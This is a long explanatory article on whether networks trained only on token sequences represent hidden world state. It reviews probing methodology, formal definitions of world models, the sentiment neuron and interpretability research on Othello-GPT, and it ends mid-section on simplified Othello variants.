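# Whether neural networks trained only on inputs and outputs represent hidden state, and how anyone could tell

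## What is in dispute, and what would count as representing a latent state

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, developers gather examples of inputs with their correct outputs, run the network on the inputs, and use an automatic procedure that gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. This is called next-token prediction. Tokens can also be moves in a board game or turns in a taxi ride, and researchers have trained the same kind of network on both.

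Most training data come from a situation that the data never show directly. The record of a chess game lists the moves but not the board positions they were made from, and a list of a car's turns leaves out where the car was on the map. A *latent state* is a fact about the situation that produced the data, and is never itself part of the network's input. Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction leads a network to represent latent states, and part of the disagreement is over what "represent" should mean.

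### Moves in, a legal move out

Tic-tac-toe illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, and a game is recorded as the list of squares in the order the players took them, so "5, 1, 9" means that X took the centre, O the top left corner and X the bottom right. A network is trained on many such lists, always to produce a legal next square given the list so far. It is never given the board, the rules or the fact that square 5 touches square 6. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the output.

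If the outputs become flawless, the network might contain something like a lookup table that gives a legal reply to every possible list of moves. This is feasible because fewer than a million lists exist. Or it might contain many local rules, such as "If 5 is in the list, do not produce 5." Nine such rules, one per square, keep the output legal until somebody completes a line, and sixteen more, one for each line and player, detect that the game is over. No single rule involves the whole board. Or the network might keep track of the state of the nine cells, each empty or holding an X or an O, updating it with every move and using it to determine the legal moves.

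All of these designs answer every list of moves correctly, so we cannot tell them apart by their outputs on ordinary games. The differences appear when training has covered only some of the games and the network is given inputs that are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike its training data. If every training game began in the centre, a table has no row for a game that begins in a corner, and rules that happened to fit the training games may fail, while an updated board still works. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects older cases of this weakness in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. One network classified photographs of skin lesions well, but it relied partly on the presence of a ruler, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had one beside them. Another played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels.

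### Two positions

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks, bytes or sounds. By meaning they mean a relation between expressions and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to convey. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and an octopus taps it. The octopus is very good at finding statistical patterns but has never seen anything on land. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But the other islander then describes a coconut catapult she has invented, and later begs for help fending off a bear with only some sticks,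 and the octopus does not know what a coconut or a stick is.

On this view, more eavesdropping would not help, because the messages don't contain what is missing. Bender and Koller give a version of the argument with computer code, in which a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever being shown what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to execute one. They concede that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner that can recognise and interpret the tests would have some access to what programs do.

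The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction about outputs. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced nonsense when given the bear emergency in the original paper, whereas a current chatbot gives sensible advice. The comparison is not clean, because current systems also train on images, human ratings and the results of running code, and the argument exempts systems with that sort of extra data. Still, whether a system gives good answers no longer distinguishes the two sides, so the dispute is now about how it produces them.

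Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made a broader claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to how probably they combine, and wrote that its text has no grounding in communicative intent or in "any model of the world". Moves in a board game convey no communicative intent in the relevant sense, so a network that tracked a board perfectly would not refute the 2020 thesis about intent. It would count against the 2021 claim, or at least against the idea that prediction from form alone cannot produce a model of anything behind the form.

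Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds the opposite position. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he says that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network which predicts text accurately learns a compressed and usable representation of the world that produced it. Bender and Koller also use the word "projection", describing the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form. Both sides can therefore agree that the data are a projection, but they disagree about whether a learner can recover what was projected. Bender and Koller call the attempt hopeless for a learner that cannot test its guesses about the intents, while Sutskever thinks that predicting text accurately already involves recovering the world behind it.

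*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) turned the disagreement into an experiment. It contrasted "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that produced the data, with internal representations of that process. It reported finding a representation of the board inside a network trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello. Much of the later work follows the same pattern. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, language-processing researchers split almost 50–50 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

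The sceptical argument has since come to rely less on memorised text. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes what language models learn as "bags of heuristics", scores of disconnected rules of thumb that work in particular situations and may contradict one another. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* uses the same phrase to make the same argument. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that a video game explicitly stores where each character stands and what the player is carrying, whereas language models are meant to work without any such record. This is a vastly larger version of the second tic-tac-toe design, and it is much harder to rule out than the lookup table. Nobody can store a table of all Othello games, but a large enough set of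 rules might give the right move nearly every time.

### Reading a network's activations, and changing them

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output on a given run. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every position in the sequence has its own vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads from and adds to. By the last layer, the vector at the final position holds what the network needs to predict the next token.

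To find out whether activations encode some fact, researchers train a *probe* on them. They run the trained network on many lists of moves, save its activations at some layer, and label each run with the fact of interest, such as whether square 5 is empty, X's or O's. Then, without changing the original network, they train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the label from the saved activations, and test it on runs it was not trained on. A *linear probe* can use only a weighted sum of the activations.

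A probe's accuracy means little on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering that requires a *control baseline*, which is the same probe's score under conditions where success would be trivial. The probe may always guess the most common label, work from the raw input, or work from an untrained network with random weights. Probes often do surprisingly well on untrained networks, because random weights jumble the input without destroying it.

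Another control uses random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model whose activations were then widely used to represent words. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same each time the word appeared. No language model can have learned such labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The probes did almost equally well on the real task, but they differed in selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's term for real-task accuracy minus control accuracy. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear probe.

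Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably just makes it easier to identify the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks internally, still describes the same check. The check works best for facts about single words, as Belinkov notes, and it is less clear how to scramble labels for anything larger.

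Even a selective probe shows only that a fact can be read from the activations, not that the network makes *causal use* of it, meaning that the output depends on it. The usual test for causal use is an *intervention*. Researchers stop the computation partway, change the activations so that the probe reads a different state, and let the remaining layers run. If they switch square 5 from empty to taken, a network that uses its board should stop proposing 5 and keep its other proposals. Probes and interventions can both mislead, which matters for nearly every case in this field, but they can be used to build a definition.

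### A definition in terms of simple maps

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) combined these tools. They had seen heated conversations where it was unclear what people were arguing about, and they wanted criteria that an experiment could check.

The world W can be anything from a game to the people who write product reviews. An observation function α turns W into input data X, and the network is a function f from X to outputs Y. Cutting the network somewhere in the middle splits f into f₁, which maps inputs to the activations Z at the cut, and f₂, which maps those activations to outputs. The model M is a simplified picture of the world, such as a board of nine cells. The map φ₁ goes directly from W to M, while g computes M from the activations and is in effect a probe.

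```
X ──f₁──> Z ──f₂──> Y
↑         │
α         g
│         ↓
W ──φ₁──> M
```

The activations contain a world model if both routes from W to M give the same result:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circles mean "after", so the right-hand side reads from right to left: observe the world, run the first half of the network, then apply the probe. For tic-tac-toe, probing the network that has received only the list of moves should yield the same nine cells as looking at the real board.

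So far, any function g satisfies the definition, because φ₁ can be defined as the result of following the long route, which makes the equation true by construction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. The class for g might be weighted sums, single activations or very small networks. The class for φ₁ may have to be whatever a person can readily judge, which they admit is vague.

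Board games show why a probe's simplicity matters. A list of moves determines the board, so any network that merely preserves its input holds all the information about the board. A powerful enough probe could replay the game and work out the position itself, and its success would be evidence about the data and the probe but almost none about the network. There are reasonable arguments for more complex probes. Belinkov reports the view of Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold, and others have pointed out that a network may store useful facts in a form no weighted sum can read. Both points are right about information, but in a game we already know that a network that preserves its input has the information. A simple probe tests whether the network has also computed the position from the moves, though it can miss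 a board stored in a format it can't read.

Even with simple maps, some cases are trivial, and further conditions weed them out.

A world model is **learned** if no function as simple as the one that recovers it from the network's activations can recover it from the input. The tic-tac-toe board does not meet this condition. The list of moves can be written as 81 zeros and ones, one for each combination of turn and square. For square 5, the sum of the entries on X's turns minus the sum on O's turns is 1 if X holds the square, −1 if O does and 0 if it is empty. The same kind of weighted sum gives every other square, so finding the board in a network's activations would not show that the network had learned it. Othello is a better test because each move flips discs that earlier moves placed, and no such sum recovers the colours.

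Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give two less obvious examples. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear traces of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. And a theorem of Floris Takens shows that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity from an n-dimensional system, stacked together, normally give a faithful image of the system's full state. A network that predicts the next reading may therefore hold the full state while doing little more than keeping its recent inputs. When the input and activations differ too much in size for "equally simple" to be meaningful, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing with a random function from input to activations, much like the untrained network used as a control baseline.

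**Emergent.** The model should not be readable from the output by an equally simple function either. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry must represent happiness and anger somewhere, since its task is to report them. Tic-tac-toe again fails in part. If the network gives a fair probability to every legal move, its output displays which squares are empty, though not who holds the rest. (Many researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training; that is a different idea.)

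The causal condition ties M to the network's output. Without it, one part of the activations could contain a perfect board while the second half of the network reads only the other part. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call the model causally complete if M alone determines the output, meaning that some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. They expect this only in small artificial tasks. A weaker and more useful condition requires M to predict only some aspect A of the output. If h is the function that extracts A, the condition is h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. This equation could hold on ordinary inputs through mere correlation, so the test should also use interventions to create activations that no input would produce. In transformers, the edit may have to cover several layers, because many layers read from and write to the residual stream, and a change at one layer leaves the old information in others.

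A model may be **local**, meaning that it holds for only part of the world. A language model tuned on short texts about one narrow domain might track the objects in those texts but not in other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

The definition also allows the equations to hold approximately, as it must, since few networks do anything exactly. Both camps can use this allowance, because a network that closely satisfies the definition may still rely partly on a tracked state and partly on rules of thumb. The world model then explains only part of its behaviour.

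### The sentiment neuron

An earlier example than the Othello research comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, which reads text in sequence and updates a vector, here of 4,096 numbers, at each step. Nobody labelled the reviews as favourable or unfavourable. When the researchers later fitted a linear probe for sentiment, they found that it relied almost entirely on one of the 4,096 numbers. A threshold on that number alone classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a probe that used all 4,096.

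| Symbol | Role | For the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | reviewers, their feelings and the products |
| α | observation | writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | input | the text so far |
| f₁, f₂ | two halves of the network | the calculations before and after the cut |
| Z | activations | the 4,096 numbers |
| Y | output | the next character |
| M | the model | the writer's sentiment |
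| φ₁ | from world to model | a person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | from activations to model | picking out one unit |

The map g is extremely simple, so there is no danger that the probe has memorised its answers. The "learned" condition also holds for the same class of functions, since no single character of a review reveals its tone. It is less clear that the condition holds for a broader class. Radford and colleagues list a classifier that uses short word sequences and scores 91.87% on the same film reviews. On Yelp reviews, a linear classifier over the 500,000 most common word sequences reached 95.64%, slightly better than the 95.22% from their network's full set of activations. Sentiment can evidently be detected from fairly superficial features of a text. A sceptic could describe the neuron as a running tally of kind and unkind phrases, and the definition allows that description.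 Under the definition, a tally that follows the writer's mood and steers the output is still a world model, though of a very small part of the world.

It is also emergent, since the network predicts only the next character and sentiment was not part of its task. The evidence for causal use is an intervention in which Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the lower value as zero). The network wrote praise at 1 and complaints at −1, though some complaints also contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. In the terms of the definition, A is the sentiment of the generated text and h is a reader's judgement of it. The model is causal but far from complete, because sentiment does not determine which character comes next. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg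 mention a 2019 paper that questions the unit's role in prediction, but they find the paper's results unclear.

Any claim about what the network represents should be limited to text like its training data. More labelled examples did little to improve its representation's performance on Yelp reviews, and Radford and colleagues suggest that it had learned nothing about hospitality or atmosphere from Amazon reviews.

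### Definitions that ask for more, or for something else

By other standards, this is a modest world model. The phrase goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out actions on it, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Mitchell describes a scale of world models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, with the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a lookup table of fixed answers. The next is a map, which shows where things are, followed by an orrery, whose moving parts show where the planets will be next month. The highest is a simulator, which can also work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition covers only the map, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

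Many researchers would not call anything so static a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes reserving the term for systems that represent a state, model how it changes and generate testable predictions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) likewise requires a model to infer the state and predict how actions change it, and treats spatial maps as conceptually different. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as still surprisingly ambiguous. The claim that a network "has a world model" can therefore be true under one definition and false under another, even when researchers agree about the network itself.

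A deeper split separates all definitions that look inside a network from those that judge it by its outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat the world as a finite set of states, with fixed rules for which tokens are legal in each state and where each token leads. A network *recovers* that world if, after every valid sequence, the continuations it can generate are exactly the valid ones. They prove that this is equivalent to getting the set of legal next tokens exactly right every time. A behavioural test that accepts nearly correct predictions can also be passed trivially. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and a model always gives each column a probability of one seventh. The model contains no information about the board, but its predictions are valid in more than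 99% of states because columns are so rarely full.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a behavioural definition for agents, systems that receive a goal and choose actions. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They extract it from choices alone, by presenting the agent with goals of the form "achieve this or that" and noting which option it goes for, since a competent agent goes for the likelier one. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the error of the estimate is at most

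√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the probability of a fifty-fifty transition can be estimated from its choices to within 0.1. No procedure can extract a non-trivial estimate from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for the immediate result of its next action. The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment completely, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond that case. The theorem does not directly cover a network that predicts the next move, because such a network takes no goals. Richens and colleagues distinguish their sense of "world model" from the one in the Othello work, which concerns only the state.

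The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same program. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe that one could easily write a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. If the table lists the legal moves for every sequence, the program recovers the game exactly by the definition of Vafa and colleagues. But all it holds between the list of moves and the answer is a row number, and no simple function turns a row number into a board. That would take a second table as large as the first. Conversely, a network may hold a perfectly readable board and still produce illegal moves, because its later layers ignore the board or use it badly.

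Behavioural tests are useful because they need no decision about which functions count as simple, and they work on systems whose activations are unavailable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg prefer to look inside the network because the arguments in this area are about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to inputs outside the test. This is hardly a concern in tic-tac-toe, where a table can cover every game. Othello and chess have too many games for a table, so perfect outputs on all possible games would rule out pure memorisation. But nobody can check them all, and a good enough collection of local rules would also produce a sample of correct answers, however large.

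## Othello: a board read from a list of moves

A short program can compute the true board after every move of an Othello game, so researchers can always check what a probe reads. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. A legal move must *outflank* the opponent, which means enclosing an unbroken line of enemy discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The enclosed discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

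Because discs flip, a list of moves shows little directly about their colours. In the notation used here, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, and Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between two black ones and turns black. If White then plays C6, D5 lies on a diagonal between two white discs and turns white again. If White plays C4 instead, D5 stays black. The record of the game is "C5, C6" or "C5, C4", and D5 never appears in it because nobody can play on an occupied square.

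### Twenty million random games

For the 2022 experiment, Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token and wrote every game as a list of tokens. They then trained a transformer, which they named Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. It had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input shows that C4 lies below B4, or that the game has rows, colours or players.

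One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On games kept out of training, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%. An untrained network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time.

To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a new network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. The network's top choice was still illegal in only 0.02% of cases, on lists of moves it had never seen. They acknowledge that different lists can lead to the same board, so training may have covered some of the test positions through other lists. Even so, the network could not have memorised the test lists, which were its only input.

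Othello-GPT approximates the rules of Othello very closely, but not exactly. Checking only whether its top choice is legal is a lenient test. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so an ideal network would divide all its probability equally among the legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves and found that it grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the network does worse after a pass, which the list of moves does not mark. Its top choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that followed a pass.

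### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations after each layer. Always guessing "empty" is wrong for 47% of squares. The table shows each type of probe's lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
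| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer. It takes weighted sums of the activations, replaces any negative sums with zero, and takes weighted sums of the results. At one layer of Othello-GPT, it misread only 1.7% of squares. When Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on that layer of the untrained network, it misread 26.2%. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, in a form that appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

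The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, not the network, may have computed the board. The comparison with an untrained network only partly addresses this. It shows that the probe could not compute the board from a random jumble of the moves, but training might only have arranged the moves so that the probe could. Li and colleagues therefore turned to interventions.

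### Flipping one disc

Suppose that a game has left a white disc on C4, and we want the network to continue as if that disc were black. Let x be the vector of activations at the latest move, and let B′ be the same board with C4 changed. The edit moves x a small step at a time:

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading of the activations, and L measures how far that reading is from B′. The derivative gives the direction in which L grows fastest, so subtracting it brings the reading closer to B′, and α sets the size of the step. Training uses the same calculus to adjust weights, but here the weights of both the network and the probe stay fixed, and only the activations change. After enough steps the probe reads a black disc on C4, and the network's remaining layers run on the changed activations.

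Li and colleagues show one such edit in detail. They changed the colour of C4 after the fifth layer, but the sixth layer reversed the change, and the probe read the original colour again. They repeated the edit after each later layer, and eventually the later layers stopped reversing it. The network's output then matched the legal moves for the edited board exactly, as it had for the real board before the edit.

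The corrections illustrate why an edit to a transformer may have to cover several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a single edit pushes the output in the right direction, but less than edits at several layers do. So when an intervention at one layer has little effect, the network may still be using the representation elsewhere.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 test cases, each with one disc to change. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's top N choices and counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves chosen in their place. Without the edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors per case, because its predictions were still for the original board. With the edit, it averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

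The unreachable boards are the more informative test because no training game produced them, so the network cannot have matched them to whole boards from its training. But this test does not rule out local rules. An unreachable board still consists of ordinary lines of discs, and a rule that looks at one line would work on it as well as on any other board.

The same technique can show which squares matter for a particular move. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top prediction fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network many other squares mattered too, which makes sense for a network trained on the moves of people trying to win.

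### Mine and yours

The earlier linear probe failed largely because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained new linear probes on the network that Li and colleagues had released. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer.

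A linear probe reads black and white poorly because a disc's colour depends on a product. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but cannot multiply the two together, as a probe with a hidden layer can. Identifying empty squares requires no such product. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would misread half of the 47% of squares that are occupied, or about 23.5% of all squares. The best linear probe for black and white did only slightly better, with an error rate of 20.4%.

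A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of probe cannot read this variable, coded in this way, from the activations. Li and colleagues had drawn a conclusion about the network's format from labels that seemed natural to a person looking at a board. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, a 2026 study of a network trained on the steps of Sudoku solutions, found a similar mismatch. That network organises its information around rows, columns and boxes, the units to which Sudoku's rules apply, rather than cell by cell as a human analyst would expect.

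In Othello, too, the network's coding suits its task. The rules for legal moves are the same for Black and White with the colours swapped, so a network that codes each disc as the current player's or the opponent's needs one set of rules instead of two. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of this coding in the network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves in the list to the current one. Some heads draw only on the current player's earlier moves and others only on the opponent's.

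The linear result also allows a much simpler intervention. Each label corresponds to a direction in the activations, and adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for C4 to the residual stream at every layer changes C4 to "mine" in the model's represented board. This left 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erases a disc. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which cannot replay a game, so there is little reason to worry that the probe itself computed the board.

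A classifier can guess much of the board without computing flips. Garg built a baseline by giving one only which squares had been played, by which player and how long ago. This is in effect the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, and the classifier got 80% of squares right. In the same analysis, the linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so its success is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg notes that a baseline that also estimated flips by a rule of thumb would narrow the gap.

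Another concern about probes is that the researcher supplies the labels, so the board might be only one of many patterns that a researcher could find with enough labelled data. Sparse autoencoders look for recurring directions in activations without any labels, and Wong (2025), in *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves*, reports that they can recover the directions that earlier probes found. The network's representation of the board also seems to have more structure than 64 separate probes would reveal. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treat "which square" and "whose disc" as separate concepts that combine to form that representation.

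### A bag of local rules

A person would follow the game by updating the board after every move, which can take 60 steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers at each position, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed, including at earlier positions. If the board after move 20 is not complete until the fifth layer, the first four layers can't use it at move 21. The network must therefore compute the board in some way other than updating it after every move.

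The network can easily find the empty squares, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared, and the attention heads of the first layer can gather the tokens that have. Nanda and colleagues' probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy straight after those heads had run. Working out who owns each disc is harder. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that subtracting the "flipped" direction changes the predicted moves accordingly, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. This is puzzling because the network cannot apply the flips one after another, and they took it as a hint about how the rest of the computation works.

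Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that the network adds up many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. One rule that they traced through the weights pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is right when the new disc has just captured the line below it. But the rule checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, so it sometimes fires when one of them should still be "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error. Across many games, Lin and colleagues saw the probe's reading of a square rise and fall from layer to layer, as expected if imperfect rules were outweighing one another.

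Lin and colleagues found clearer rules in the part of the network that turns the board into legal moves. Besides attention heads, each layer contains 2,048 *neurons*, units that respond to a weighted sum of the residual stream and add a fixed vector back to it when active. The researchers counted 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as a diagonal of two enemy discs with a friendly disc at the far end, with between 15 and 18 patterns for each square. They identified 610 neurons that each detect, almost without error, a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in three middle layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Switching one off in those layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, where these neurons lower the probability of their moves, switching one off raised that probability by 15%.

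Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions with at most four in a row, to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs just flipped. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons each explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

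A finer test suggests that the rules are real but incomplete. For each of the 60 squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make it legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first. If the neurons do what their trees describe, the move's probability should fall when the diagonal makes it legal but not when the row does. It fell by 0.057 in the first situation and 0.031 in the second. For the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, it fell to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, about ten times as often as in the control positions. In the other 92.3%, something else in the network preserved at least 1% of the move's original probability.

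Researchers have had less success finding single-neuron rules for how the network constructs the board. Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tested whether individual neurons flip discs by rules such as "the line running in this direction ends in this square, so flip the two discs before it". Maar assigned neurons to such rules and then, for a given move, suppressed every neuron except those whose rules applied. If the hypothesis were right, the remaining neurons should have flipped the correct discs. They did no better than with all neurons suppressed, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that many stayed active. Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, because the test covered only one family of rules and the code may have contained a bug.

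Maar had more success explaining what the attention heads do. They seem to copy each square's owner from earlier positions in the list, giving more weight to recent moves and most of all to moves that flipped the square. In one game, an early layer represented D3 as white at move 19 although Black had captured it at move 16, and the next round of copying corrected the error. This account predicted the heads' effect on a square's owner 81.8% of the time, and Maar calls it a rough approximation.

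These results are compatible. Singh and colleagues found their rule-like neurons mainly in layers 5 and 6, which determine the moves, and describe the earlier layers as building up the board in a more distributed way. Maar tested neurons for flipping discs, which is part of building the board. Simple rules in single neurons therefore describe fairly well how the network gets from a board to a move, but less well how it gets from the moves to a board.

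### Whether the rules compete with the board

Othello-GPT's "bag of heuristics" is mostly a way of building and using a world model, although sceptics about language models use the phrase to mean the opposite of one. Some of its rules update a representation of the board, and others read from it. The rule about A4, for example, changes the network's record of who owns B4, C4 and D4. The neurons that Singh and colleagues explained respond to the contents of squares, and trees given the probe's readings of the activations predicted these neurons about as well as trees given the true board. The local rules for tic-tac-toe in the previous section, by contrast, led straight from the list of moves to a legal square, with no board in between.

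One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. If the checks ran in parallel, an observer without the source code could mistake them for unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all of them. One such description is "Look along each of the eight directions for enemy discs followed by one of your own", which covers all 1,036 patterns. Nobody has shown that the network's rules follow from anything so short, and the network does use separate neurons for the same pattern in different places. Another commenter replies that a transformer might have no more efficient option, because it has to check every square at once and would need a copy of the rule for each.

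The sceptical reading still affects how far one should trust the board. Unlike an exact algorithm, overlapping rules can all fail on an unusual position. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may explain the network's occasional illegal moves, though nobody has yet traced those errors to particular rules. Evidence also suggests that the network sometimes chooses moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the network's leading moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were often legal at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read, and this became more common towards the end of the game. When few squares are empty and most of those are playable, a rule such as "empty and surrounded by enemy discs" may be enough. Edits to the board still changed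 the network's moves in those late positions, so the network seems to use the shortcut alongside the board.

The network trained on championship games shows weaker evidence of representing the board than the one trained on random games. Probes recovered the board from it less accurately, and it made far more illegal moves. Cao and colleagues recount that in Vafa and colleagues' compression tests, it also accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board.

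### When a network needs a board

The board that Othello-GPT represents depends partly on Othello's rules. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on simplified versions of the game. In one, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. Captures still flip discs but are much rarer, with 0.27 flips per move compared with 2.2 in ordinary Othello. In another, discs never flip, so each disc's colour follows from its square. A third version has the easier placement rule and no flips.

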